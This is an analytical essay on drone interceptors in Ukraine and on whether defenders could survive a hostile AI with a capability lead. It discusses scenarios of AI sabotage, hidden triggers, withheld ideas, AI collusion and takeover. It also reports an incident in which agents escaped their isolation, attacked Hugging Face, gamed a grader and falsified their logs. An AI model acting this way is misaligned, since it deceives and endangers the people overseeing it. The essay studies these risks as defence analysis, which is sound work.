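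Crews also found ways to use old interceptors against jets. The original Sting is slower than the jets but can catch them on some parts of their route, and in September and October it shot down more of them than any other interceptor drone, according to its maker, Wild Hornets. In the same statement, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *В Украине запустили производство высокоскоростного перехватчика реактивных "Шахедов"* (2026), the company announced in early December that the Sting S had finished its first combat trials and was entering limited production. It had sent the first batches to combat units for wider testing and was still preparing for full production. Ukrainian forces had also received the jet-powered Alexa Spatium by 23 November, about three months after the defence ministry approved it.

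Meanwhile, Russia has stopped making the Geran-3 in favour of two faster models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. An interceptor commander told Reuters that Russia is also fitting drones with systems that detect approaching objects so the drones can accelerate away. Ukrainian intelligence believes that a Geran-6, capable of up to 1,000 km/h, is already in test flights, according to ua.news' *Russia Tests the Geran-6 Jet Drone*. If Russia can mass-produce the Geran-6 soon, the Sting S may reach full production just as Russia starts replacing the drones it was designed to catch.

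### Did the delay lie in ideas or in production?

Ukraine had warning of Russia's jet drones. *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026) includes a photo of a jet-powered Geran-3 that Ukraine recovered intact in September 2025. *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports Syrskyi's warning on 4 June 2026 that Russia planned to double the share of jet drones in its strikes to 50%.

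Ukraine also had many interceptor designs. Beskrestnov recalls a meeting the previous winter at which all eight interceptor makers told the defence minister that they had a solution for jet-powered Shaheds. By September, more than 60 companies were working on the problem, according to Zelensky. Centrum.cz (2026), a weaker source, cites the defence ministry as saying that 42 new types of interceptor had been approved since the start of the year.

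However, those designs hadn't faced realistic tests. The eight companies had flown their drones at test ranges, and too few jet-powered Shaheds were available to test against. Combat later exposed problems with turning, control, launching, fuel and locking on to the target. Beskrestnov blames a lack of constant oversight and regular checks under real conditions.

AI could have helped with some of this. Engineers can use simulations to predict quite well how an aircraft handles at 400 km/h, so a good AI design tool might have caught the control problems before July. AI would have been less useful for predicting how Russian operators would dodge. Even without AI, Ukraine could also have built some fast target drones in the winter and made the eight companies chase them.

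Ukrainian officials disagree about how hard it is to mass-produce interceptors. Beskrestnov thinks that any manufacturer with a proven model and enough money can increase output, because it can order the parts quickly. But Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, says in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that a jet-powered interceptor isn't difficult to build but is difficult to produce in large numbers at a price comparable to its target's. Cheap jet engines cost $15,000 to $20,000 and reliable ones $45,000 to $100,000, while Ukraine's older interceptors typically cost less than $2,000 each. Russia has at least two factories for such engines and buys more from China, while Ukraine can make only small quantities.

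Both could be partly right, since money can buy engines only if someone is willing to sell them. For 10,000 interceptors a month, the cheapest engines would cost $150 million a month. Reliable ones would cost at least $450 million a month, or $5.4 billion a year. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion next year on jet-powered drones and similar weapons. He also said on 2 October that an engine shortage was slowing the development of interceptors, which suggests that parts were already a problem before mass production began.

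Most companies had still not got past testing at that point. On 6 October, 14 of the 20 jet-interceptor makers working with the air force were flying tests, six had some success against jet-powered drones, and the air force considered three promising, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Air Force works with 20 interceptor drone makers, 14 in test flights*. The air force was also still training the crews, who learn basic piloting before interception.

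Paperwork can add to the delay. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Koretsky on scaling jet drone interceptor production*, Prime Minister Serhiy Koretsky described reducing checks and paying manufacturers in advance. But joint projects with European companies can spend years on testing, technical approval and procurement, according to a Ukrainian charity official quoted in UNN's *Ukraine is seeking a cheaper alternative to expensive surface-to-air missiles* (2026). An AI could fill in the forms in minutes, but officials would still have to read them.

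About 11 weeks passed between the failed July test and the first reported kills by the Sting S, and another 10 weeks passed before its maker announced limited production. An AI that instantly designed a perfect interceptor in early July would have saved only part of the first 11 weeks, because someone would still have had to build and fly it. It could have shortened the next 10 weeks only by making some of the combat trials unnecessary.

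Ukraine would probably have gained more by starting earlier. More than nine months passed between the recovery of the Geran-3 and the surge in July, enough time for three 90-day cycles without help from AI.

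## How large a lead the attacker's AI could hold, and what could offset it

Ukraine spent much of 2026 catching up with Russia's drone designers, but both sides were human. A hostile AI could also be months ahead of the defenders' best AI. Whether the defenders could survive that lead depends on how much more capable AI becomes in a few months, and on whether they have enough other advantages to offset it.

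### The dispute about six months

The size of the lead came up in the comments under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs would lose if they were six months behind a hostile one, because the better AI might think of a strategy they had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was speeding up its own development. But he expects that the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would by itself set a careful company back by more than three months.

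Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, replied that a six-month delay seems fine. Large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, and he thinks an AI takeover would take years too.

Who is right depends on what the attacker does with its lead. Suppose both sides start with equally large industries that double every year once AI runs them, and the attacker starts six months earlier. It then has 2^0.5 = 1.4 times as many factories as the defenders, who could perhaps make up for this with cheaper weapons. If industry doubled every two months, the same head start would give the attacker 2³ = 8 times as many. Davidson's argument is strong as long as factories are slow to build, but much weaker against attacks that need no new factories. For example, if the attacker's AI finds a flaw in the software of the defenders' existing drones, it can exploit the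 flaw the same day.

### Surviving is not winning

Kokotajlo accepts that defences like Buterin's might stop a hostile AI from winning in a single blow, but he doubts they would stop it from winning the war. He argues that even if the AI can't hack France's power grid, France still has to beat an army of robots and drones from the automated factories of the United States and China.

Even if both sides had equally good AI, an attacker with the American and Chinese economies could build far more drones than France. Those economies together are roughly 15 times as large as France's, so if both sides spend the same share on drones, the attacker builds about 15 for every one France builds. If the attacker's industry also doubles every year while France's stays the same size, the ratio reaches 60 to 1 after two years. France could therefore survive the first strike and still fall further behind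 every month.

France has some advantages. It only has to defend itself, and the attacker has to bring its drones across an ocean or a continent. But these advantages don't grow as the attacker's industry expands.

The better hope is that the attacker never controls both industries. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggested that the US government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different units use different systems. Kokotajlo replied that this would slow the US in its race with China, and that in his scenario the government already trusts its leading AI. Separate systems also help only if they don't all turn against people together, which depends on whether any of them is aligned.

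### What a few months are worth

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates a doubling time of a little over four months, based on an 80% chance of completion.

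A lead therefore multiplies the task length by 2^(lead / doubling time):

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 8 months | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| 12 months | 8.0 times | 17 times |

If the defenders' AI can handle tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two days' work, an attacker's AI that is six months ahead can handle tasks that take 45 to 66 hours, or one to two weeks' work.

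The attacker isn't necessarily three or four times as strong. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which an AI can easily try again and again, while designing a drone also takes engines and test flights. In some parts of an engagement, such as assigning weapons to targets, a better AI has little left to gain. The lead probably matters most in planning, deception and hacking, where nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

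### How far behind the followers are

The gap between today's AI models gives a rough idea of the lead one developer could hold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test using photos of furniture assembly, which may be closer to designing hardware.

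The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't train for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that also applied to Epoch AI's four months, the true gap would be nearly eight months. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. A hostile AI inside a company could be one of those, as it is in *AI 2027*.

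Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the followers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they write that the newest open models can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that drove the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue. For a defender, having an AI that can do a task at all may matter more than how many months it trails the attacker's. An AI that can write reliable aiming software is useful even if the attacker's AI could write it faster.

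### Why leaders stay ahead as the technology spreads

A leading AI developer can often keep its lead even as AI gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to any given level, so more developers can reach that level (the access effect). They also let the leader train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The leader therefore reaches each new capability first and has a more capable model by the time others catch up to that level.

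They give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold drop, so the cost halved about every six months. At this rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's current level when costs have fallen tenfold, which takes

log₂(10) × 6.3 months ≈ 21 months.

By then the leader can train a model that would again cost the follower ten times its budget. The follower eventually gets every capability, but always 21 months after the leader.

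In practice the gap can widen. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies have raised their spending faster than others, keep their best algorithms secret and build their own chips. They add in a footnote that AI good enough to do research could improve the leader's algorithms and hardware.

That last possibility matters even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose AI makes research three times as fast, and the follower makes every advance exactly six months after the leader. The leader would then be ahead by 18 months of progress at the ordinary pace. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months at that ordinary pace, the leader's AI could complete tasks 23 times as long as the follower's, rather than 2.8 times as long. Even the three-month gap that would make Kokotajlo more hopeful would mean tasks 4.8 times as long, a bigger difference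 than a six-month gap makes today.

A lead can shrink when staff change jobs, spies steal models, or companies publish theirs. A model may also reach a performance ceiling, beyond which further improvement makes little practical difference. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The leader has little room to improve on such a task, so the others catch up. Aiming a gun is probably similar, but outwitting an opponent is not. In direct competition, they argue, even a small advantage can bring outsized rewards, as when a slightly faster trader takes most of the profit.

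One proposal is for the leading developers to use their lead for defence, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works well as long as the leader is on the human side. If the hostile AI is ahead, it finds the flaws first. The defenders could still have more computing power and run more copies of their AI, which helps with work they can divide up, such as checking millions of lines of code. More copies help much less if the attacker has an idea that none of them would think of.

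### Can extra pieces make up for less skill?

Kokotajlo says of an AI that has already won the trust of its company and government that "they are the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". Defenders who react in time might at least have the better hand. People have played many thousands of games against superhuman programs that start at a disadvantage, and the results give some measure of how much a better hand helps against a superior player.

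In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of its pieces. The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero has special versions for this. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an afternoon in which good club players and a few masters played 31 games against Leela. Leela started each game without a rook, about an eighth of its material by the usual point count. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

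Chess ratings turn such results into a measure of skill. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Leela scored 71%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 155 points over a field with an average rating of 2166. The project estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2400, typical of an international master, to break even when given an extra rook. When given an extra knight, which is worth less, the human needs about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

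At rook odds, much stronger players did no better when they had less time. The table also shows results for other handicaps:

| Leela's handicap | Time for each human | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Field rated 2166 on average | 71% |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | World top 50, rated 2714 on average | 75% |
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 83% |
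| Knight | Blitz | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | 88% |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 41% |

Leela Chess Zero's team calculates from the two rook results that the longer games are worth about 600 rating points to the humans. Having an extra rook instead of an extra knight is worth only about 200. Nakamura's results are consistent with this. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. He lost at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5.

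Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela project, offered $300 in 2026 to the first titled player who could beat the chess engine Leela when it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the players one extra second per move. Even then, only Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, had a winning score, 20 to 14. The extra second lowered Leela's rating by more than 100 points, although the players had also had some practice by then.

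If anything in this carries over to war, it is that defenders should value warning time as highly as extra weapons.

### An opponent that expects mistakes

How much a piece is worth also depends on how well the program predicts human play. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 describes playing Stockfish, another superhuman program, at piece odds. The amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. A commenter explains that Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it passes up risky attacks that would work against people. The Leela version that gives queen odds was trained against a model of strong human players, and it beats much better players than this amateur.

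Results against grandmasters at knight odds show the same difference. Komodo Dragon, an earlier program, won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 games over three matches, a score of 33%. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a specially trained Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against Lenderman. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more in odds chess than finding the best move. A superhuman attacker that had studied its opponents would presumably take Leela's approach and create confusion on purpose.

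In Jerusalem, the humans who won exchanged pieces until their extra rook decided the game. They had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with 92%. Drawing was easier. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela generally allowed a draw by repetition while it was still far behind. A draw may be enough for defenders who only want to survive, although a real attacker could use a ceasefire to build more drones.

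All of these people played without help from a chess program, and Kaufman refused to pay anyone he suspected of using one. A player with an extra rook and a program a few years out of date would almost certainly beat Leela, because the older program also plays with well over 97% accuracy. This is the best support in the games for Buterin's side of the dispute. A modest material advantage can be decisive when a task has a performance ceiling and the weaker AI is already near it, but the weaker AI may need a very large advantage if it makes mistakes that the stronger one can predict, as the humans did.

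### Beating a superhuman program with a bad one

Experiments with Go programs have shown that an opponent can also win without matching the other side's skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program played huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to any position. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The training took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

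The resulting program won 97% of its games against a KataGo that played far better than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which took over an hour. The program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the program then surrounds and captures. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

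One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without a computer's help. Knowing this one blind spot let him overcome KataGo's superhuman skill even after he gave it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

If the superhuman attacker has such a blind spot, defenders wouldn't need an equally good AI to exploit it. But they would have to find it first, and the method requires a copy of the opponent to practise on. They might have a copy if the attacker is an escaped model whose developer kept the original.

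The attacker can also practise against a copy of its opponent's AI, and it would probably have an easier time getting one than the defenders would. It only has to capture one interceptor drone to get the software that steers thousands of others. If the defenders rely on open-weight models, which do the most to close the gap in AI, those are the easiest to practise against because the attacker can download them.

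Using different models helps somewhat. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' program won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. But human players who understood the trick could adapt it and beat both. A superhuman attacker could presumably adapt its tricks too.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

It is surprisingly hard to remove the blind spot. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and then trained new attackers against each:

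| Defence | Result against the known attack | Best result of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the ring trick | Never lost | Won 92%, using 8% of the computing spent on the defence |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost a few per cent at most | Won 90%, using 26% of the defended program's computing |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% | Won 78% |

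Most of the successful attacks were variations of the same trick, which people can easily learn to avoid. Letting the defended program think longer helped. After nine rounds of repair, having it examine 65,536 positions per move cut the last attacker's success rate to 42%. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines two designs and loses far less often to the original attack, which had previously succeeded 70% of the time. But Tseng and colleagues note that a hybrid of this kind is still vulnerable to some ring positions.

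Tseng and colleagues found that, over the nine rounds, discovering new attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the program against them. This finding favors defenders, even though Tseng and colleagues take their results as a sign that attackers have the advantage. Once defenders have seen an attack, they can stop that exact attack with relatively little computing. An attacker that probes with a few drones at a time therefore reveals its methods one by one, which it could avoid by saving them for a single large attack.

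### What a board game leaves out

In war, unlike in chess and Go, each side can hide things from the other. An attacker can hide a new type of drone until the day it uses it, and defenders can hide their stocks and move their sensors. This helps whichever side is better at guessing what the other is hiding, which is probably the superhuman attacker. Secrecy also makes practice harder. Wang and colleagues' program could lose any number of training games without warning KataGo, but an attacker risks revealing its tricks if it tests them on real defences.

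War also has no fixed rules. Unlike chess players, the two sides can build new weapons during the fight or take control of each other's. Suppose each side has 100 drones and the attacker hacks 20 of the defenders' and takes control of them. The attacker now has 120 drones against 80, a three-to-two advantage. The defenders' advantage in weapons therefore helps them much less if the attacker can hack those weapons.

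The largest difference from chess may be that the attacker chooses the time and place. A chess player with an extra rook has it on the board from the first move, but defenders' extra interceptors may be out of range of the attack. Suppose defenders have 1,000 interceptors spread evenly over 20 cities, and an attacker has 300 drones. The defenders have more than three times as many, but if the attacker sends every drone at one city, the drones outnumber the 50 interceptors there six to one. Interceptors that can reach a jet-powered drone only within about 24 kilometres of their launch site can't protect the next city. To match the attack, the defenders would have to know where it was coming and truck interceptors there beforehand, or build 6,000 so that every city had 300.

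## Whether the defenders could trust their own AI

Defenders with 6,000 interceptors could be worse off than defenders with none if the software that steers them helps the attacker. AI therefore helps the defenders only if it stays on their side. Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin was that nobody in his own scenario knows how to build such an AI. He and the other commenters also described several ways defenders could lose the use of their AI without noticing.

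### Designs that leave out what matters

Buterin expects people to have much better defences by 2030 because AI will have invented them. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out under Kokotajlo's post that the leading AIs could then fail to invent whichever defence would stop them, or supply a poor version. A hostile AI that designs interceptors could give them a camera program that ignores targets with one paint pattern. The defenders could fly 29 tests without a failure and still miss this, because nobody would think to paint the target that way.

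Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back ideas without being caught. He suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts have a great idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence that it is withholding ideas, and its developers can train it to stop. He hoped that this training would carry over to other subjects and perhaps remove the AI's hostile goals. The training might also teach the AI to withhold ideas more carefully.

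Suppose the AI leaves out two important ideas, and the experts have a 20% chance of thinking of each. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Finding one wouldn't prove that the AI withheld it deliberately, because an honest AI also overlooks things. An AI that expects the comparison can list everything the experts are likely to think of and hold back only what is beyond them. That list would still be useful to the defenders, because human experts already knew most of what Ukraine lacked in 2026, such as fast target drones and cheap jet engines.

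Kokotajlo thinks a hostile AI could run many impressive defence projects and neglect the few that would work, without having to hide the neglect very well. He compares this to OpenAI today. If outside experts listed the ten best ways to stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, the company might well be doing none of them. Few people would take this as proof of bad intent, because they disagree about what the company ought to do. Finnveden objected that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusts the AI, but in his scenario the leadership trusts it. Davidson himself thinks it unlikely that the company would make the effort.

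### Defences that the attacker takes over

A loyal AI can still be hacked. Buterin's first two conditions, local control of physical security and defences that can't all be hacked at once, address this. He worries that governments will get lazy and all depend on one contractor, such as the American software company Palantir. He would rather they combined locally developed systems with open-source ones.

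Suppose 20 cities use the same defensive software, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way into it and disabling all 20 at once. If the cities instead use four unrelated systems, with five cities on each and the same 10% risk for each system, the chance of losing all 20 falls to 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The chance of losing at least five rises to 34%, but the average loss is two cities either way. Using four systems is therefore better if the main goal is for some cities to survive. However, if all four systems use the same chip, and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in it that disables them all, the chance of losing every city is at least 5%.

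Buterin admits he is more optimistic about hacking than most security experts. He expects developers to use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it, leaving attackers little to find. He makes exceptions for programs whose purpose is hard to define and for programs that don't need much security. Drone defence partly fits the first exception, because it is hard to write an exact rule for telling hostile aircraft from friendly ones. He also concedes that in the short term an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would discover many flaws. Defenders whose AI is months behind would face roughly that kind of attacker.

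Some researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, share his optimism. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* cites a paper in which they expect engineers to be able to design practical safeguards for critical US infrastructure against a future superintelligence. Finnveden is more doubtful about physical defence. He thinks local police forces with their own AI probably couldn't compete with a national military run by a hostile AI.

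The harm from a successful hack also depends on the kind of defence. Buterin prefers defences that protect people directly over systems that hunt attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a central hunting system and attack people with it. An attacker who takes over 6,000 interceptors gains 6,000 weapons, but it can't do much with a net over a transformer or a buried cable. Kokotajlo replies that such protection isn't always feasible, and that societies catch murderers instead of giving everyone body armour. With drones, for example, a net that stops a small one won't stop a large one with a heavy warhead, so defenders would still need some weapons that an attacker could turn against them.

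### AIs that side with each other

Using several different systems helps much less if the AIs behind them all go wrong in the same way. Demski argues that even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Suppose each of five companies has a 50% chance of producing a hostile AI. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five AIs are hostile is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a flaw in the shared methods makes every AI hostile, and that otherwise each AI independently has a one-in-six chance of being hostile. Each company's risk is still 50%, but the chance that all five AIs are hostile is now 40%. Finnveden fears that if the AIs were all hostile, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide up what they took.

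Davidson asked why hostile AIs would side with each other instead of with some group of people. Only one of them has to change sides to expose the rest, and people can openly offer it a reward. He thinks people have an advantage in making these offers because they can use courts and laws they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a coup are already lying and breaking the law, so they have less reason to believe each other's promises.

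Suppose three hostile AIs have a 60% chance of seizing power together and would then split everything equally. Each can expect 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% of the total. If one of them is 90% sure that people will keep their word, it should accept any offer above about 22%. If it is only 50% sure, people have to offer more than 40%. But some AIs might value 1% of everything almost as much as a third of it. People could win over such an AI by offering 1%, as long as it thought they were more likely to keep their word than the takeover was to succeed.

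Finnveden supports offering AIs deals but doesn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thinks it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources, even if that would save them. Davidson replied that a few people could make a smaller offer. But a few people can't easily give an AI legal rights that later governments won't take away. Finnveden also expects the AIs would try to make sure each of them kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they wouldn't have to rely on promises. He adds that once AIs reach some level of capability, people probably couldn't judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson thinks people could still understand some simple evidence, such as signs that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its company's computers.

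Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because it would betray them once they were no longer useful and would rig any tool it gave them for checking whether it was keeping its side. This is a serious objection to deals that depend on the AI's good behaviour for years. It matters less if the AI immediately delivers something people can check for themselves. If it shows the defenders a hidden trigger in their interceptor software, they can test and remove it, and they keep that benefit even if the AI betrays them later.

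### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents have already cooperated on a large scale without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, on a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages on a message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

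This is strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves within days. They divided up the work and developed rules for vetoing each other's plans, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But they often coordinated badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. At least one agent, and possibly a few, refused to go along with the group. A LessWrong post, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

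The incident is weaker evidence that AIs from rival developers would cooperate. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from a single internal model, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents are therefore a better comparison for a defence that runs thousands of copies of one model than for one that uses several unrelated models.

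It also shows very little about any wish to seize power. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated program scored the test, so they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were often impossible. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI that was often unreliable.

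For defenders, the more immediate problem is reliability. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records they noticed were small experiments aimed at the scoring program, but such records could also mislead a person who reads the transcript. An air defence commander who checks the AI by reading its logs would therefore need logs that the AI can't change. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

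METR has documented dozens more incidents like OpenAI's across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This fits Demski's argument that similar training produces similar faults, although METR thinks researchers still need to find out the motives behind the incidents.

### Leaders who trust the wrong system

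Evidence of such faults doesn't help if the people in charge have already made up their minds. Kokotajlo says the leaders in his scenario decide in late 2027 that their AI is aligned, and that everything they see afterwards seems to confirm it. The AI is also better than any human at politics and persuasion, so it can steer them away from precautions.

Good behaviour is weak evidence of loyalty if a disloyal AI would behave well too. Suppose leaders start out thinking there is a 30% chance that their AI is disloyal. A loyal AI passes their tests 95% of the time, and a disloyal one that recognises the tests passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that it is disloyal is

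(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 29%.

The leaders have learned almost nothing, but they may feel much safer. If the tests caught half of all disloyal AIs, a pass would lower the risk of disloyalty to 18%. Lifland therefore thinks that being able to evaluate an AI's alignment by 2028 matters more than being able to build an aligned human-level AI.

Buterin's third condition was that people must still want to defend themselves. To protect them from persuasion, he would give them AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. An early example is a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. He thinks it might be enough for the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions to have such an AI, even if it were slightly less intelligent than the AI trying to persuade them.

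Kokotajlo doesn't see who would build the adviser. In his scenario, the only company close to OpenBrain is Chinese, its AI is also hostile, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked more broadly why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots encouraged.

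Leaders can check some of an AI's military advice without an adviser. If the AI claims that a new gun hits 90% of drones, they can test the gun on drones. But if it recommends putting every interceptor in the country under one control system, they may not discover that this was a trap until the system attacks them.

### Narrow programs as a way out

The defenders could avoid some of these dangers by using narrow AI wherever it is good enough. A program that only tracks drones or aims weapons could still make mistakes, such as losing track of a drone, but it wouldn't make them on purpose. It also couldn't persuade a minister, recruit other programs or wait years for a good moment to strike.

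These programs can still harm their owners through mistakes, as happened to Patriot crews in Iraq, or because someone has tampered with them. Small programs are easier to check for tampering and tend to have fewer flaws. If software contains one serious flaw per 10,000 lines, an aiming program with 20,000 lines has two, while a command system with 10 million lines has 1,000. However, many narrow programs contain a trained neural network, a long list of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. The defenders then have to rely on tests, which may miss a hidden trigger. And if they ask an untrustworthy general AI to write the aiming program, they could again be depending on an AI they can't trust.

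Narrow programs are also much worse at planning than a general AI. Suppose an attacker sends 30 cheap drones at the same city every night for a week. A program that places interceptors according to recent attacks will move more of them to that city, and on the eighth night the attacker strikes somewhere else. A human planner might suspect this trick, but a superhuman attacker could presumably design others that human planners don't recognise. A general AI would be more likely to recognise them.

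One compromise is to let a general AI give advice but not control any weapons. It could suggest where to put the interceptors, human officers would decide, and narrow programs would do the aiming. A disloyal adviser could still give bad advice, but it couldn't itself turn the weapons on the defenders. Waiting for officers to decide matters little when they have hours to plan. During an attack they may have only seconds, so the defenders would have to settle most of the plan in advance.

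### Programs that hunt a rogue AI

Restricting an AI may be a greater disadvantage when it has to fight another AI directly. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread through computers around the world. One option is a "hunter/killer" program that would search for the rogue AI on those computers and delete it.

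A program built to fight a rogue AI would have to break into other people's systems, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be mutually exclusive. If people restrict the program tightly, it may lose to an AI without such restrictions. If they give it the same independence as the rogue AI, they may end up with two rogue AIs. He also considers programs that would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. These would ideally have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

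The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered devices. Vermeer thinks this advantage could make up for the restrictions, if an AI's abilities depend closely on its computing power. He considers programs of this kind more likely to work than the other options he examined, but still highly speculative.

Both of the other options would badly hurt the defenders too. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. That could cripple the country's power grid and probably many of its radars, while shielded robots kept working. The other option is to shut down the internet, which has more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea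 cables, plus many private connections. He concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and agree on a joint response before one begins.

Vermeer's dilemma applies to drone defence mainly where a general AI directs the battle. An AI that moves interceptors between cities has to outwit the attacker, and the more freedom its owners give it, the more harm it can do if it is disloyal. The program that aims an interceptor only has to hit a drone, so its owners can restrict it tightly with little loss of performance.

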